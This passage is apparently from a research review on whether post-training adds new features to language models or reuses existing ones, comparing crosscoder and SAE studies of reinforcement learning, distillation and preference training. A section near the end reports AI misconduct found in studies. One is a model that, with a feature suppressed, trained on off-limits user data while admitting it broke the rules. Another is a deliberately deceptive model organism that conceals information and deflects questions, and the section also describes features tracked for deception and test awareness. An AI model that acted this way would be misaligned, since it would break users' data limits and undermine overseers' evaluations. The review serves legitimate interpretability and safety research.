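For two of the models trained by reinforcement learning, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two benchmarks. In control experiments, choosing the type of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and replacing the vectors with random ones of the same length made the hybrids worse than the base model. The smallest hybrids added a vector on only 5–9% of tokens, so it is very unlikely that the vectors supplied the answers.

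Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. The first conclusion is better supported, but the vectors were trained against the reasoning model's output, so the experiment shows that the base model can take these steps when steered, not that it already uses the same directions. The researchers acknowledge that poor recovery for the distilled models could mean either that those models have new mechanisms or that the method failed to find suitable vectors.

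In *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, Baek and Tegmark (2025) looked for new features in distilled Qwen models using a crosscoder with 32,768 latents, most of which the base and distilled models shared. Among the latents most specific to the distilled model were some for noticing a mistake, often with the word "wait", and for checking an answer. Adding one latent's direction made the model reason at great length about simple questions such as 5 − 1. When they removed reasoning-related latents with a relative norm above 0.5, the distilled model became much less likely to produce words such as "wait" and "therefore", while the probability of these words in the base model hardly changed.

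The comparison is partly circular, because a relative norm above 0.5 means the latent's direction is longer in the distilled model, so removing it takes more away from that model. The latents most specific to the base model also sometimes fired on reasoning. Baek and Tegmark suggest that these latents represent only the word "wait", partly because steering with them did not make the base model correct itself more. But their crosscoder used the L1 penalty, so latent decoupling is another possible explanation. Latent Scaling could test this.

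### Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on the same data

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, present the best direct evidence that some training methods add many features. They trained two models from the same base model on the same dataset, one by supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's reasoning and the other by reinforcement learning. The supervised model had many latents with a relative norm above 0.8, some of them near 1, while the reinforcement-learning model had very few above 0.8. The pattern held for Qwen3-4B-Base, for Qwen2.5-7B and, in a further test, for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

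This comparison is strong because it treats the two methods equally, but its crosscoders used the L1 penalty. If supervised fine-tuning strengthens more features than reinforcement learning does, complete shrinkage will make more features look new after supervised fine-tuning, even if neither method added any. The supervised comparison also produced many latents exclusive to the base model, which Shi and colleagues interpret as features that training discarded. We would also expect latents exclusive to each model if training changed when old features fire, as in Mishra-Sharma and colleagues' artificial data.

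Shi and colleagues also looked for features that help the reinforcement-learning model on tasks outside its mathematical training. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and kept features that were more active in the trained model on all five tasks. This gave 50 features for the smaller model and 16 for the larger. Removing them made the trained model fail on 14–46% of these questions, depending on the model and task. Setting them to a high value in the base model made it answer 12–56% of the questions correctly.

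These effects are hard to interpret because the questions were selected so that the trained model starts at 100% and the base model at 0%. Almost any disturbance will therefore lower the first score and raise the second. Random guessing among four options would raise the base model's score to 25%, which is more than some of the reported gains. Removing and amplifying the same number of random latents would provide a baseline. If the effects are real, the gains from amplifying latents in the base model suggest that reinforcement learning strengthened features that were already useful there.

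The way they measured the latents' activity raises another problem. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, explain why a crosscoder cannot reliably encode one of two similar models by itself. Let $W_B$ and $W_C$ be the two encoders. For activations $x_B$ and $x_C$, the joint encoder computes

$$W_Bx_B + W_Cx_C = (W_B+W_C)\,\frac{x_B+x_C}{2} + \frac{W_C-W_B}{2}\,(x_C-x_B).$$

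When the two activations are nearly equal, the last term is tiny. Training therefore determines the sum of the encoders but leaves their difference close to its random starting value. Using $W_C$ alone restores the full effect of that random difference. Shi and colleagues encoded each model separately in this way, so some of their selected latents could reflect random differences between the encoders. Such latents might well recur across tasks because the encoders stay the same, and this could explain part of the overlap between tasks, which reached more than 80%.

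### Feature use under on-policy distillation

Yu and colleagues avoid the problem with what they call the swap readout. They give the crosscoder the same activation $x$ as both models' inputs, so it computes $(W_B+W_C)x$ and the random difference cancels. Applying this readout to the model before and after training shows how the use of each latent changed.

Researchers used feature comparison to study on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own responses and a teacher model scores every token. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model with three different teachers and fitted a BatchTopK crosscoder to the original model, the trained model and the teacher together. In all three cases, no latent had more than half of its decoder length in the trained model. Across 3 million tokens, no latent fired at least ten times before training and never afterwards, or the reverse.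 Between 98.2% and 99.6% of the frequently used latents changed their firing rate by less than 20%.

The crosscoders found 42 latents that belonged mainly to one of the two larger teachers and 30 that belonged mainly to the other, so the method can detect such differences. The trained models did not acquire these latents. The third teacher, a version of the original model with further reinforcement learning, had no such latents either, which agrees with Shi and colleagues' result for reinforcement learning.

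The changes that did occur disproportionately involved latents for words that mark a decision in the reasoning, which made up 12% of the 50 latents that changed most but only 0.4% of the dictionary. After training with the reinforcement-learning teacher, a latent for "wait" fired 35% less often, and one for "maybe" and "perhaps" fired 42% more often. In the teacher itself, the first fired 34% less often than in the original model, and the second 52% more often.

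A second experiment tested whether supervised training adds features before distillation begins. Yu and colleagues first trained a small Qwen model on responses written by its later teacher. This raised its accuracy after distillation but produced no new features. They then added the change in feature use caused by supervised training to a model that had only been distilled. Its average accuracy rose from 18.6% to 21.3%, close to the 21.9% of the model with both kinds of training. Removing the change from the model with both kinds reduced its accuracy to 19.2%. Applying the same changes to randomly reassigned features had neither effect, so the result depends on which features training strengthened or weakened.

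### What preference training rewards

Preference training may favour presentation over substance. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained a small adapter to raise or lower SAE features in instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models. The model and SAE stayed fixed, so the adapter could learn only which existing features to adjust. They trained it on preferred and rejected responses with SimPO, a method similar to DPO.

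The adapter increased the proportion of active latents related to style, such as formatting and punctuation, by 155% in the 2B model and 256% in the 9B model. The proportion related to ethics, safety and honesty fell by 44% and 54%, respectively. Disabling the adapter's changes to style latents raised the 2B model's loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while disabling its changes to ethics and safety latents raised it to 2.63. In the 9B model, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 with the style changes disabled and to 2.67 with the ethics and safety changes disabled.

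This shows that the training objective can reward style, but the adapter may not be a good substitute for ordinary preference training. The adapted 9B model scored 0% on school mathematics, while a public version trained with ordinary SimPO scored 78%. Its win rate on open-ended answers also fell from 34.7% to 0.2%. A new 9B adapter trained without access to style latents still reached a loss of 2.62, so style was useful but hardly necessary. Applying the fixed SAE to the ordinary SimPO model would show whether that model relies on the same features.

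### Features tracked by developers

Developers can compare many checkpoints that outsiders never receive. Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* tracks how SAE feature activity on honeypots, artificial situations that give the model a chance to misbehave, changes over post-training. A feature representing fake or suspicious content became more active. Hua notes in *Tim Hua's Shortform* that a feature related to AI safety also fired more often as training went on.

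When Anthropic then suppressed the feature for suspicious content during automated tests, the model behaved unethically more often. In one case, it trained a system on user data marked as off limits while acknowledging that this broke the rules. The growth of this feature therefore probably explains part of the model's better behaviour on such tests.

Across 1,000 responses to 100 honeypot prompts, natural variation in the activity of this feature and related ones only weakly predicted which responses would be misaligned. Even with these features suppressed, the model performed about as well as Claude Sonnet 4 or better. The system card gives good causal evidence for a stronger feature but does not claim that training created it.

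According to *Section 4b*, a summary of Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system regularly sampled conversations from post-training and tracked features for deception, distress and awareness of being tested. *White-Box Interpretability* reports that the SAE came from a snapshot taken during post-training. Such an SAE can have latents for features that the base model lacks, but finding a feature in it does not show that the base model lacks that feature.

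Outsiders have followed one deliberately deceptive model through its training. James Hoffend's *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* used a public SAE to find 43 latents that distinguished responses in which the model hid something from those in which it admitted something. A comparison with the base model suggested that training had induced some of these latents and amplified others that were already active. Hoffend's *Training-Stage Analysis and Evaluator-Targeting Test on Anthropic's Deceptive Model Organism* then found that latents associated with deflecting questions appeared only after adversarial training, not after the stage that taught the model to exploit flaws. This helps identify the stage responsible, but with a fixed SAE, "appeared" means that a latent began to fire, and the base model may use the same direction on other text.

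### Reuse or addition

The evidence that post-training reuses base-model features is strongest for reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation. Venhoff and colleagues recovered most of the gain from post-training by steering base models, and Yu and colleagues found changes in how often features fire but no new features. These methods have different weaknesses, so their agreement is good evidence for reuse. Most crosscoder latents are also shared between the two models. In Gemma 2 2B with BatchTopK, about 85% have decoder vectors of similar length in both models, and only 0.2% are chat-only.

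Some methods overstate how much the post-trained model reuses the base model's features. A fixed SAE cannot contain a new feature, and BatchTopK favours latents that help reconstruct both models. Rare features may receive no latent. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders missed at least half of the known changes that Kassem and colleagues tested.

The best evidence that post-training adds new features comes from supervised training on another model's reasoning. Shi and colleagues found many model-specific latents after such training, and Venhoff and colleagues could reproduce little of its benefit by steering the base model. This kind of training could plausibly add features because a teacher's text may contain steps that the model would rarely take by itself, whereas reinforcement learning starts from responses the model can already write. The chat-specific latents in Gemma 2 2B add some support,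 since they pass a test designed to remove latents that only appear to be new.

The crosscoder results do not settle the matter, because the studies that found additions also used a different sparsity rule.

| Study | Training | Sparsity rule | Latents specific to the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baek and Tegmark | Supervised, on a stronger model's reasoning | L1 | Some |
| Shi and colleagues | Supervised, on a teacher's reasoning | L1 | Many |
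| Shi and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | L1 | Few |
| Yu and colleagues | Supervised, on the later teacher's responses | BatchTopK | None |
| Yu and colleagues | On-policy distillation | BatchTopK | None |

Yu and colleagues attribute the difference in the supervised results to the training text, because Shi and colleagues used solutions from a separate, stronger model. The sparsity rule could explain it just as well, since changing the rule alone removed most of the chat-only latents in Gemma 2 2B. Training BatchTopK crosscoders on Shi and colleagues' models, with several random starts and Latent Scaling, would show how many of the features that seemed new in the supervised model remain.
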